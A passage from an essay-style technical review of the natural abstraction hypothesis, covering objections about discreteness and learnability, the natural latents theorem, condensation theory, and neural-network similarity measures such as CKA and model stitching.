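so anyone can draw it as an arrow on a graph, with pure speed along one axis and pure temperature along the other. Suppose researchers trained a hundred systems of different designs on gearboxes and drew an arrow for every quantity that each system tracked. If discreteness holds, the arrows will bunch tightly around the two axes. If they point in every direction in between, it fails.

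A third bunch in some intermediate direction would be consistent with the claim. If the wear on the gear's teeth depended on ω · T, that product might be a natural abstraction too. But if defenders could add bunches without limit, they could describe any scatter as many bunches, so the researchers would have to say beforehand how narrow a bunch must be compared with the gaps between bunches.

Comparing the systems' predictions can't show whether they use the same abstractions. A system that tracks two different mixtures of ω and T can work out both values, so it can make the same predictions as a system that tracks them directly. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested counting systems as convergent if they made the same predictions and gave the same advice. Wentworth rejected this because the hypothesis concerns the structures inside the systems, and very different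 structures can produce the same behaviour.

Researchers therefore have to look inside the network, where their tools can mislead them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who studied language models that seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly as they grew. The jump disappeared when answers were scored by how many symbols were wrong instead of simply as right or wrong. Sharp boundaries between concepts could also be an artefact of the measuring tool. A tool that breaks a network's activity into a list of separate features will produce such a list for any network. A careful test would first try the tool on an artificial system built to use a continuum.

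A continuum of abstractions would seriously weaken the hypothesis. If abstractions are discrete, a rough indication is enough to pick one out, just as "the town near the river mouth" is enough if there is only one town there. On a continuum, a learner might have to distinguish rotation speed ω from ω · T^0.1, where T is absolute temperature. If T rises by a tenth, the two diverge by only about 1%, which a learner with noisy examples would never notice. At five times the usual temperature they differ by about 17%. Two minds could agree about "speed" in every gearbox they had seen and disagree about it in an unfamiliar one. Wentworth hopes to specify human concepts precisely without first building a detailed model of human values. This requires values to affect only which abstractions a mind picks from a fixed list, and there is no such list if abstractions form a continuum.

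It would also make convergence hard to refute, because any two systems would have concepts that were alike to some degree, and nobody could say how different the concepts had to be for convergence to have failed.

One reader argued that concepts lie on a continuum and could shift with small changes in a mind's values, training or senses. The reader compared this to sending a picture of a dog using only 100 colours, where the best set of colours shifts a little if the picture changes a little. Wentworth answered with his analogy of the six clumps. Each analogy fits a different kind of data, so it would be useful to find out which kind the world contains.

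Researchers can partly measure this by plotting how much of the information that matters far away a summary captures as they allow it more numbers. For a gas, the curve rises steeply, then flattens after three numbers, so the gas itself determines where to stop. If the curve for most things rises smoothly, each mind will stop where its own capacity runs out, and what it drops will depend on what it cares about. Another reader recalled that about eight traits of plant species, such as height, seed size and leaf thickness, reduce to two dimensions that hold some 80% of the variation. The reader saw no clear reason to stop at two, or even to go beyond one.

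Distance raises the same difficulty. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before it could reach another galaxy. Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether levels of abstraction are discrete or blend gradually into one another, and they suggest looking for plateaus, which are ranges of distance over which the surviving information barely falls. Clear plateaus in many ordinary systems would support discrete levels, and a steady decline would count against them.

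### Too many abstractions

In *Take 4* of his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, Charlie Steiner (2022) worries that there are too many natural abstractions. People talk about one another in many ways, each with its own concepts, and they call more than one of these concepts "human values". If none of them is natural, nobody can count on an AI system to have learned the right one. But if one is natural, Steiner finds it just as plausible that nearly all of them are. He adds that nothing forces them to be discrete.

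His example is human values, on which Wentworth takes no position, but the worry also applies to ordinary concepts such as trees. Foresters, botanists and children may disagree about whether palms, bamboo and bonsai are trees. Wentworth accepts that concepts can be finer or coarser. He mentions a people with seventeen notions of snow, and thinks each notion is still unambiguous.

Ten well-chosen examples could single out one of a thousand separate versions of "tree", so the number of versions alone is not much of a problem. But similar versions agree about nearly every ordinary case, and a teacher may not think of the odd cases that tell them apart. Steiner concludes only that the structure of the world largely, rather than almost entirely, determines which concept is picked out, so people have to choose their examples with more care. This is not evidence against claim 1a. Only the continuum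 would count against claim 1b, and Steiner argues that one is possible, not that anybody has found one.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. The more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour a concept, the more natural it is, and AI systems will tend to use the most natural version. The reply also includes a guess that the most natural version of human values is *not* quite the set of values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. One commenter thought this conceded Steiner's point, and that seems right.

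Still, researchers could test the graded view by ranking several versions of a concept by how much data and computation each takes to learn, and only then looking inside a range of networks. The versions that are easier to learn should turn up more often. If the ranking made no difference to how often each version appeared, that would be evidence against the graded view and would weaken Wentworth's argument that minds converge because natural abstractions save computation.

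### What a mind can learn

A later reviewer of Chan, Lang and Jenner's post thought they had left out a weakness. The claim is about what minds learn, but the research makes little use of learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs. Without that theory, nobody can say which abstractions are learnable.

Information can be plentiful in the world and still be too hard to extract. Suppose someone copies an encrypted message onto a thousand disks. The scrambled text is highly redundant, because an observer can recover it from any of the disks. With unlimited computing power, the observer could also try every key and read the message, but no realistic mind will learn its contents.

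A learner can also have enough data to identify a pattern but too little computation to find it. In one example, each string of 1,000 zeros and ones has a label that shows whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. If the labels are accurate, a computer can quickly find the positions from a little over 1,000 examples by solving linear equations. If one label in ten is wrong, a few thousand examples still contain enough information to identify the positions, but no known method would finish in a practical amount of time.

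Steiner points out that once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, it gets no higher score for finding another, so the abstractions it learns may also depend on where its training started. Wentworth partly allows for this when he limits the population to products of local selection, since step-by-step improvement cannot reach every useful structure, but he has no theorem about which structures it does reach.

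A theorem of that kind might have the form: any learner in class C that sees N examples and performs M steps of computation will acquire abstraction *a* with probability at least 0.95. Claim 1c would then be much easier to refute, because researchers could train learners past N and M and count how many lacked the abstraction. Nobody could object that the training had been too short.

### Concepts that no part of the world carries

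Claim 2 faces a possible counterexample that requires no experiment. A reader of the 2023 review looked at a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor and asked where the number three was. You can work out a gear's speed from any patch of it, but you can't tell from the sweater that there are three objects. Yet every numerate person has the concept of three, and it would be very surprising if a capable machine lacked it.

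A defender could answer that claim 2 covers only physical things, not mathematics. This restriction would not be ad hoc, because Chan, Lang and Jenner had already noted that the theory does not directly cover mathematical concepts. But it would exclude some of the concepts that minds are most likely to share.

Other counterexamples are open to dispute because whether information is redundant can depend on the variables used to describe a system. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 on a line or both near −1, each with its own small random error. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. If we instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, only the midpoint reveals the side, and the information is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. If a critic found a widely shared concept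 that was not redundant, a defender could therefore say that the critic had chosen the wrong variables.

Wentworth thinks physics determines which variables to use, because influences travel locally and so a sensible description does not mix variables from distant regions of space. One of the three reviewers doubted this, because a centre of mass mixes the positions of many particles and is still reasonable to use. Defenders can remove the difficulty by committing to local variables before a test.

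A physicist who read the review suggested another reason why quantities like temperature and pressure are so useful: people can predict their future values from their present ones without knowing what each molecule is doing. Most quantities cannot be predicted this way. Redundancy and self-prediction often occur together, so the familiar examples cannot show which property leads minds to learn a quantity. To find out, researchers would need quantities that have only one of the two properties. If capable systems reliably learned the self-predicting quantities and ignored the merely redundant ones, that would be strong evidence against claim 2, though the systems would still be converging.

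## When two systems have the same abstraction

Suppose four machines monitor the same gearbox. The first stores the gear's rotation speed in revolutions per minute. The second stores the speed of the gear's rim in metres per second, and the third stores the rotation speed in encrypted form. The fourth doesn't store a speed, but it records how every atom in one patch of the metal moves, and anyone could calculate the speed from that recording. Two researchers could agree on every fact about these machines and still disagree about whether all four share an abstraction or only the first two do. Researchers therefore can't score a test of convergence until they define what it takes for two systems to have the same abstraction.

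### Words and behaviour

The simplest test of whether two systems have the same abstraction is whether they use the same word for it. Quine gave the best-known reason to distrust this test. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, one of whom says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing at more rabbits doesn't help, because wherever one of these things is present, so are the others.

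Comparing all of two systems' behaviour is stricter than comparing their words, but Wentworth rejected this test because very different structures can produce the same behaviour. For example, suppose 36 points on a page fall into four clumps, arranged in two pairs. One program predicts each point from all the points before it. Another chooses a centre for each pair of clumps, then a centre for each clump, and then scatters points around each clump's centre. If both programs are accurate, any given arrangement of points has the same probability under both, but only the second program has a variable that stands for a clump.

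A theory of shared concepts has to specify when two models match internally, not only in their predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out to solve this version of Quine's problem.

### Information and encoding

Information theory provides a definition that looks inside. Let A be the variable that one system tracks and B the variable that another tracks. They carry the same information if each determines the other:

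H(A | B) = H(B | A) = 0.

The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once we know B. A gear's revolutions per minute and its rim speed count as the same abstraction if we know the gear's size, because each then determines the other and both H(A | B) and H(B | A) are zero. A recording of the gear's atoms does not count as the same abstraction as its rotation speed, because the rotation speed does not determine how each atom moves.

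The encrypted speed passes, since each speed has exactly one encrypted version. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider this a gap in Wentworth's theory. Their example is a one-way permutation, a rule that reshuffles a set of values and is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. A standard candidate takes a number x, raises a fixed number g to the power x, and keeps the remainder after division by a prime p. With g = 2 and p = 11, the number 6 gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 9. The numbers from 1 to 10 produce each remainder from 1 to 10 exactly once, so the remainder always determines x. With such a small prime, anyone can work backwards in at most ten tries. With a suitable prime of several hundred digits, nobody knows a method that would finish on an ordinary computer. Yet the mutual information is as high as it can be:

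I(x; g^x mod p) = H(x).

A mind that stored only the remainder would have all the information about x and no practical way to use it.

The objection matters only for abstractions with very many possible values. Someone who knows the encryption rule can encrypt every three-digit speed and see which one matches. But Wentworth and Lorell also want to cover concepts like "dog", and they count the typical dog genome, about 1.2 gigabytes of data, among the things that dogs have in common. Nobody could try every possible genome of that size. Wentworth accepted the objection completely in 2023 and said that the encoding of abstractions had been his main work for the past month.

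A stricter definition would require both systems to encode the abstraction in the same way. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of the convergence claim covers circuits, the small computations inside a network, as well as the information in it. But requiring identical encodings would be far too strict. Renumbering a network's neurons while keeping all the connections would change how every pattern of activity is written down, but not what the network computes. A usable definition has to ignore some differences, and similarity measures differ mainly in which ones they ignore. A definition that ignored only the order of the neurons would treat Celsius and Fahrenheit as different abstractions, while one that ignored every reversible change would again count the encrypted copies as the same abstraction.

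### A short and faithful translation

Wentworth's criterion falls between these extremes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he asks whether a human concept has a faithful and robust translation into a system's internal language that isn't "super-long". A faithful translation picks out the right things, and a robust one still does so in unfamiliar situations or when the system pushes hard towards a goal. In the worst case he describes, the translation would be too long to fit inside the system.

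The length of a translation matters because somebody has to find it. A teacher needs at least L yes-or-no examples to single out a translation of L bits, by the same counting argument that Wentworth applies to learning words. That is practical for 100 bits but hardly practical for ten million.

But length alone doesn't exclude the one-way permutation. A program that undoes it needs only a few lines, which try each x in turn until one gives the right remainder. The program is short and perfectly faithful, but for a large prime it would run for longer than the universe has existed. The criterion therefore needs a limit on running time too, which Wentworth does not mention. With that limit added, the three definitions give these verdicts:

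| What the two systems track | Same information? | Same encoding? | Short, fast translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutions per minute; rim speed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speed and temperature; speed × temperature and temperature | Yes | No | Yes |
| A long description; its scrambled version | Yes | No | Only into the scrambled version |
| Rotation speed; a recording of one patch of atoms | No | No | Yes, from the recording to the speed |

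The last row looks wrong. The speed is easy to calculate from the recording, so the translation is short and fast, but few people would say that a recording device has the concept of rotation speed. One remedy is to compare the translation with the shortest fast program that finds the concept in the system's raw input. For the recording, the two programs are the same, so the device has contributed nothing.

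Suppose a program that finds trees in photographs from raw pixels is ten million bits long, while one that finds them from a certain network's internal activity is 200 bits long. With these invented numbers, it would be natural to say the network has the concept of a tree. If the second program were nine million bits long, the network would have contributed little to finding trees. Wentworth hasn't said how long is too long, but comparing the two lengths would at least give a scale for judging that.

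In the second row, one system tracks speed and temperature, and the other tracks temperature and the product of the two. Each can translate into the other's terms with a single multiplication or division, so they have the same abstractions by Wentworth's criterion. They still count as different under claim 1b, because it requires real systems to use speed and temperature themselves rather than mixtures. A short translation may therefore be enough for someone who wants to find human concepts in a machine, but anyone testing discreteness also has to compare encodings.

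### The theorem on natural latents

The main formal result concerns information. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a model of the same environment. Two parts of that environment, X₁ and X₂, are observable. To explain them, each agent uses a latent variable, a quantity that the agent does not observe directly. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. The agents make the same predictions about the observables:

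P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

The theorem also needs two conditions on latent variables. The first is mediation, which means that the latent accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who already knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The second condition is redundancy, which means that either part is enough to work out the latent:

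Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. The temperature is approximately a natural latent, because a thermometer in either chunk would reveal it, and because the chunks have nothing else in common.

According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's:

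H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = 0.

Given Bob's latent Λᴮ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λᴬ, so Λᴬ is independent of itself given Λᴮ. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has no remaining uncertainty, so Λᴮ determines Λᴬ.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, as long as his satisfies mediation. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition, so only natural latents come with the guarantee.

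If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two latents carry the same information. If only Alice's latent is natural, Bob may have her concept only in the sense that the recording device has the concept of speed. The converse relies on this possibility, because an agent who uses X₁ as a latent has only stored the data.

The two systems also agree only on information, so the one-way permutation is still a problem. If temperature is a natural latent, so is any reversible scrambling of it. Mixtures of variables qualify for the same reason. For a gas whose temperature T, pressure P and density can all vary, any two determine the third, so the pairs (P, T), (T, density) and (density, P) are equally good natural latents.

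Neighbouring systems can sometimes separate the quantities in such a pair. If two gases push on each other through a movable wall that blocks heat, their pressures become equal while their temperatures may differ, so pressure alone is a natural latent between them. If the wall is fixed but lets heat through, they share temperature instead. A mind that dealt with both arrangements would have a reason to track pressure and temperature separately. This is a better argument for discreteness than the theorem provides, but it requires a world that contains both arrangements.

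### A coin in two batches

Few real latents are exactly natural, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Let ε₁ be the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's latent is known, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either part leaves. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

If both errors are small, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's.

The worked example in *Natural Latents* is a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Each batch gives an estimate of the bias with a typical error of at most 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. Let Alice's variable be whether the first batch had a majority of heads, and let Bob's be the bias. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε₁ = 0. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, except sometimes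 when the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

With batches of five, the typical error in the bias can be as large as 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. A fair coin gives at least four heads in nearly one batch in five. The majorities of the two batches disagree about 22% of the time, compared with about 2% for the long batches. The uncertainty rises from 0.058 bits to about 0.67, and the theorem's limit becomes 1.34 bits. That limit adds no constraint here, because a yes-or-no variable never has more than one bit of uncertainty.

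The majority satisfies redundancy approximately but is not a natural latent, because two batches from the same coin have more in common than which side came up more often. The bias explains everything they have in common, but its infinitely many decimal places can't all be recovered from a batch. An approximate natural latent would have to be a rounded bias. The more coarsely the bias is rounded, the easier it is to recover from either batch, but the less it explains of what the batches share.

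The only difference between a few flips and a thousand is that a few flips make the approximation much worse. So almost any two related things have a natural latent if someone accepts a large enough error, and anyone who plans to look for natural latents in real systems has to say beforehand how large an error would count as failure.

### What an experiment could show

The theorem is a proved statement about probability distributions, so no experiment can refute it. If two minds turned out to have unrelated concepts, that would mean only that at least one of the theorem's conditions had failed. But experiments can show that the conditions rarely hold in the cases people care about, or that the translation the theorem guarantees is too slow or complicated to use. Either result would make the theorem poor support for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

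The conditions are demanding. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, and shared genes explain much of the correlation, but nobody can work out the genes from one person's height. No interesting quantity can be calculated exactly from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone, so there is no exact natural latent. Bob's latent must also account for everything that connects the two observables, which a weak or badly trained system may not manage. Finally, the two agents must make the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the predictions match exactly.

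Ordinary objects also pose a problem. One reader pointed out that no single atom of a dog shows whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Large chunks are more informative, especially if they contain DNA. But the reader also imagined a tiny machine in which the position of one part is consistent with several states of the whole, so an observer has to look at many parts together to know the machine's state.

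Wentworth replied that this was an active topic of research. People can recognise a dog from much less than all of its atoms, so he would like a condition requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough. The obvious version fails, because someone could construct variables so that a message can be recovered from any 2% of them, even though no single one carries any information about it. Such a construction needs enormous variables, and he hopes a limit on their size will rule it out.

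Another reader argued that the set of all individual trees has no natural latent. Acacias share many features that firs lack, so even someone who knows everything that is true of trees in general can learn more about one acacia by looking at another. The reader proposed a solution in two stages, where each kind of tree has a natural latent over its members and "tree" is then a natural latent over the kinds. This is plausible, but it means that two minds must already agree about the kinds before the theorem applies to "tree".

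Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect minds to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts relate, so a system with little room for information should tend to use it. It also contains everything that each part reveals by itself, so it suits a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs. They describe both as intuitive expectations. An experiment could contradict these expectations, though not the theorem, for example by showing that networks with little capacity predict well without using the natural latents available to them.

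### The choice of variables

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. The earlier example of two particles, both near +1 or both near −1, shows what happens to the theorem when the division changes. Let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the positions be

X₁ = S + E₁ and X₂ = S + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are small independent errors with the same bell-shaped distribution. Either position reveals S, and once S is known the positions have nothing else in common, so S is a natural latent for practical purposes. Now describe the same particles by their centre of mass and their separation:

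C = (X₁ + X₂)/2 = S + (E₁ + E₂)/2

D = X₁ − X₂ = E₁ − E₂.

D no longer contains S. If the errors are normally distributed with equal spread, the sum and the difference are independent, so C and D share no information and the only natural latent between them is a constant. An agent who uses C and D can still read S from C, but the theorem no longer identifies S as a natural latent.

Besides his argument that influences travel locally, Wentworth points out that an agent's senses do not normally deliver mixtures of five distant patches of the world. If each variable describes one patch, the agents can still disagree about how to describe the patch, but this does no harm. For any reversible function g,

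H(Λ | g(X₁)) = H(Λ | X₁),

so redundancy survives the change, and mediation does too.

Jenner was tentatively sceptical. Describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seemed very reasonable to him, so he thought Wentworth must have meant something narrower by "reasonable" than physicists do. Small local changes can also add up. If someone mixes the first variable with the second, then the second with the third, and so on down a line, each step involves only neighbours, but the result mixes variables from one end of the line to the other. Jenner did not see how to permit each step without permitting the whole series.

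A physicist who read the exchange had met the same difficulty in quantum mechanics, where several researchers are trying to define the branches of a wavefunction. They require the definition to stay the same under any change within one region of space, but not under changes that mix regions. This supports Wentworth, because the rule is principled and people adopted it for other reasons. But it doesn't settle how large the regions should be. A single molecule isn't enough to determine the temperature of a gas, so two agents who both respect locality could still find different natural latents if one divided space more finely than the other.

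Another objection is that the approach is circular. One reader thought that choosing to define "dog" by fur, bark and genome relied on already knowing what dogs are like. Wentworth and Lorell answer that many choices of features lead to the same group. Sorting animals by genome alone would pick out much the same dogs as sorting them by face, fur and bark. Researchers can test this without relying on intuition by choosing features at random and seeing how often the groups change.

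### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed another theory, called condensation, of when minds will agree on latent variables. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk hears all of a visitor's questions and then fetches every notebook with a matching tag. Arrangements of the notebooks are compared only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better.

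Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 100 pages of their own, and both need the same 40 pages on differential equations. If everything is in one volume, every visitor has to read 240 pages. With two self-contained notebooks, a visitor reads 140 pages for a question about one subject and 280 for questions about both. With three notebooks, one of them on differential equations and tagged with both subjects, the visitor reads 140 or 240 pages. The third arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor, and it keeps the idea that the two subjects share in a separate notebook.

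An ordinary compressed file minimises its total size, but usually has to be unpacked before anyone can find anything in it. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), calls the advantage of condensed data "local relevance", because a small part of the data is enough to answer a typical question. In the earlier example of clumped points, the program that builds each point on all the previous ones has to fetch everything to answer a question about the last point, while the other program needs only the centres, the shape of the clumps and that point's own random scatter.

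A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the amount clerks must read to answer them equals the joint entropy of the answers, the minimum that information theory allows. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond. The correspondence is between groups of notebooks, each made up of one notebook and the more general ones that clerks always fetch with it, so the two libraries may divide their contents somewhat differently.

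Condensation is closely related to natural latents. In a perfect condensation, the answer to any one question that a notebook serves is enough to reconstruct the notebook, which is the redundancy condition in another form. Researchers have since shown that any natural latent yields a condensation, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation has the advantage of handling many latents at different levels at once. It can have one notebook for all trees, another for acacias and a third for a particular acacia, whereas a natural latent contains only what all the parts share.

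*Elementary Condensation* (2026), an introduction to the theory, describes its claim as roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in a body of data are. This holds only for data that condense well, and Demski says that some data do not, even approximately. For example, take two fair coin flips and a third item that records whether they match. Any two of the three items are independent, so they share no information, and each item has to be stored separately in one bit. Reading all three then takes three bits, although two should be enough because any two of the items determine the third.

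The encoding objection also applies here. Demski points out that condensation ignores how much computation the clerks need to follow their instructions, so a notebook in a cipher that takes a million years to break would score as well as one in plain English. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simpler variant, which it calls somewhat flawed, that adds up the lengths of computer programs instead of using probabilities. This variant is closer to Wentworth's translation length, but a short program can still be slow.

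Demski also finds the rules of the desk artificial. If clerks could choose which notebooks to fetch, they would fetch the least by keeping a separate compressed answer for every possible request, with no shared ideas. He suggests penalizing storage too, so that the best library would have to balance its total size against the amount fetched on each visit. Nobody has shown that the agreement result would still hold after this change.

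Eisenstat told Demski that he finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests a single correct way to represent things. He is looking for what different agents have in common without assuming that there is a correct representation. Demski thinks Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it also specifies a correct set of latents whenever its conditions hold. But that set is correct only for a given list of questions. Eisenstat's theory starts from the questions the agents want answered rather than from observable variables, because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. In Harwood's pixel game, system A needs to know which half of the board a pixel is in, and system B needs to know whether it is on the rim. Their questions differ, so Eisenstat's theorem does not imply that their notebooks should match.

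## How researchers compare what two neural networks have learned

To check whether two trained networks meet any of these definitions, researchers have to examine the networks' internal activity. They usually give both networks the same n inputs, such as photographs, and record how strongly each neuron in a chosen layer responds. A layer of p neurons gives a table with n rows and p columns. Researchers can't compare two such tables entry by entry, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the networks may have different numbers of them. A similarity score therefore has to ignore some differences between the tables, such as neuron order, and is hard to interpret without knowing which ones.

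### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is now one of the most widely used scores. Let X and Y be the two tables, after subtracting each column's average from that column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator is large when neurons in one network rise and fall together with neurons in the other. One can get the same number by measuring how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, writing the results in two n-by-n grids, and taking the cosine of the angle between the grids, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. Scores run from 0 to 1.

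Each input can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the points does not change the CKA score, so renumbering the neurons doesn't either. Kornblith and colleagues did not want a score that ignored much more than this. A score that ignored every reversible linear change would be the same for all layers with at least as many neurons as there were inputs. They rejected mutual information for a similar reason, because it is the same for any two layers of a fully reversible network.

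"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on ten networks of the same ten-layer design, trained on small photographs from different random starting weights. Each layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another network. CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for variants of an older method, canonical correlation analysis. All the methods did reasonably well on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so CKA's advantage depends partly on the network's design.

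Corresponding layers are easier to recognise than shared concepts. Suppose one system stores the logarithms of a gear's speed ω and temperature T, while another stores the logarithms of ω · T and ω / T. The second pair is the first one rotated, reflected and rescaled, so CKA is exactly 1. By claim 1b, the two systems have different abstractions, so CKA cannot test discreteness.

CKA can also miss abstractions that are plainly the same. Suppose two systems both track speed and temperature, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The speed signal is ten times as strong as the temperature signal in one system, and a tenth as strong in the other. CKA is then 200/10,001, or about 0.02, although two multiplications would convert one system's numbers into the other's.

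The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports a more extreme case. Researchers took two identical tables and moved the point for one input in one of them. CKA fell to almost zero, although the classes of input were as easy to separate as before. The researchers could also set the CKA scores of several layers to values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behaviour. CKA is this sensitive because it squares its terms, so one distant point can outweigh all the others. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 dimensions, moving one far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001.

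Pure noise can score well. If both tables contain independent random numbers for n inputs and p neurons, the expected score is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 neurons, that is 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 for 10,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the rows of one table and recalculating the score. The corrected score is 0 unless the real score beats a high percentile of the shuffled ones, and a perfect match still scores 1. The method also corrects for depth, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes the best match more likely to be high by chance.

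No other score has clearly replaced CKA. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether several scores rate networks as less similar when their abilities differ more, as a good score should. On vision tasks, CKA did about as well as orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. No measure was consistently best across the several tests of this kind covered in the 2023 survey.

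### Mutual nearest neighbours

Another common score depends only on which inputs a network places close together. For each input, researchers list the k nearest inputs in each network, calculate what fraction of the two lists agree, and average over all inputs. Here is a small example with k = 1, in which networks A and B each arrange five pictures along a line:

| Picture | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Agree? |
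|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | Cat | Cat | Yes |
| Horse | 3 | 7 | Dog | Car | No |
| Car | 10 | 9 | Bus | Horse | No |
| Bus | 12 | 12 | Car | Car | Yes |

Three of the five agree, so the score is 0.6, while random choices would score 0.25 on average. With k = 2, only the horse's neighbours differ, so the score rises to 0.8, but random choices would average 0.5. Readers therefore need k and the number of inputs to interpret a score.

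The score ignores how far apart things are. A third network could have the same positions as A, except with both vehicles a thousand units further to the right, and still score perfect agreement with A. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves more generally that two networks that rank all the distances between inputs in the same order can pass a nearest-neighbour test and fail a CKA test. When that happens, the two networks probably have the same arrangement, but stretched in one of them. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid that calculates CKA only over pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both networks.

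A high neighbour score means both networks place the same inputs close together. It does not identify the concepts behind the grouping, and a low score may occur because k, the number of neighbours compared, is too small for the groups in the data.

### Stitching

Neither score shows whether one network could *use* what the other has learned. Model stitching tests this directly. In the procedure that *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) sets out, a researcher joins the early layers of network B to the later layers of network A, keeps both fixed, and trains only a simple connecting layer s between them. The result is the lowest error that any permitted s can reach:

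min over s of Loss(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early).

The stitching penalty is the amount by which this exceeds A's own error.

Stitching ignores every difference that s can undo. A linear connecting layer would easily translate between the two systems that gave a CKA of 0.02. If s may only rotate and rescale, stitching measures nearly the same thing as CKA, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found a strong correlation between the two. If s is very flexible, the connecting layer could compute A's concepts itself, so a low penalty would be weak evidence that the two networks had learned the same concepts.

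As *KLAS* (2026) points out, a low penalty implies that B's layer contains enough information for A's task, even if the two layers arrange it differently. The layers may still represent different things. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the connecting layer produces similar answers through activity that differs from what the receiving layer normally gets. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) supports this suspicion. It found that connecting layers trained only to get the task right could produce activity far outside the receiving network's normal range, and that the method then failed to match corresponding layers. The paper recommends training the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving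 network's own activity.

Researchers also need to stitch in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found that stitching often works in one direction but fails in the other because information has been lost. The earlier example of recording a gear's atoms is such a case.

### Translation without paired examples

A connecting layer learns from inputs whose right answers are known, so some of its success may come from what the researcher teaches it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed most of that help. They worked with embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained their translator, vec2vec, on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a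 million different passages, so the training data never included the same passage in both forms.

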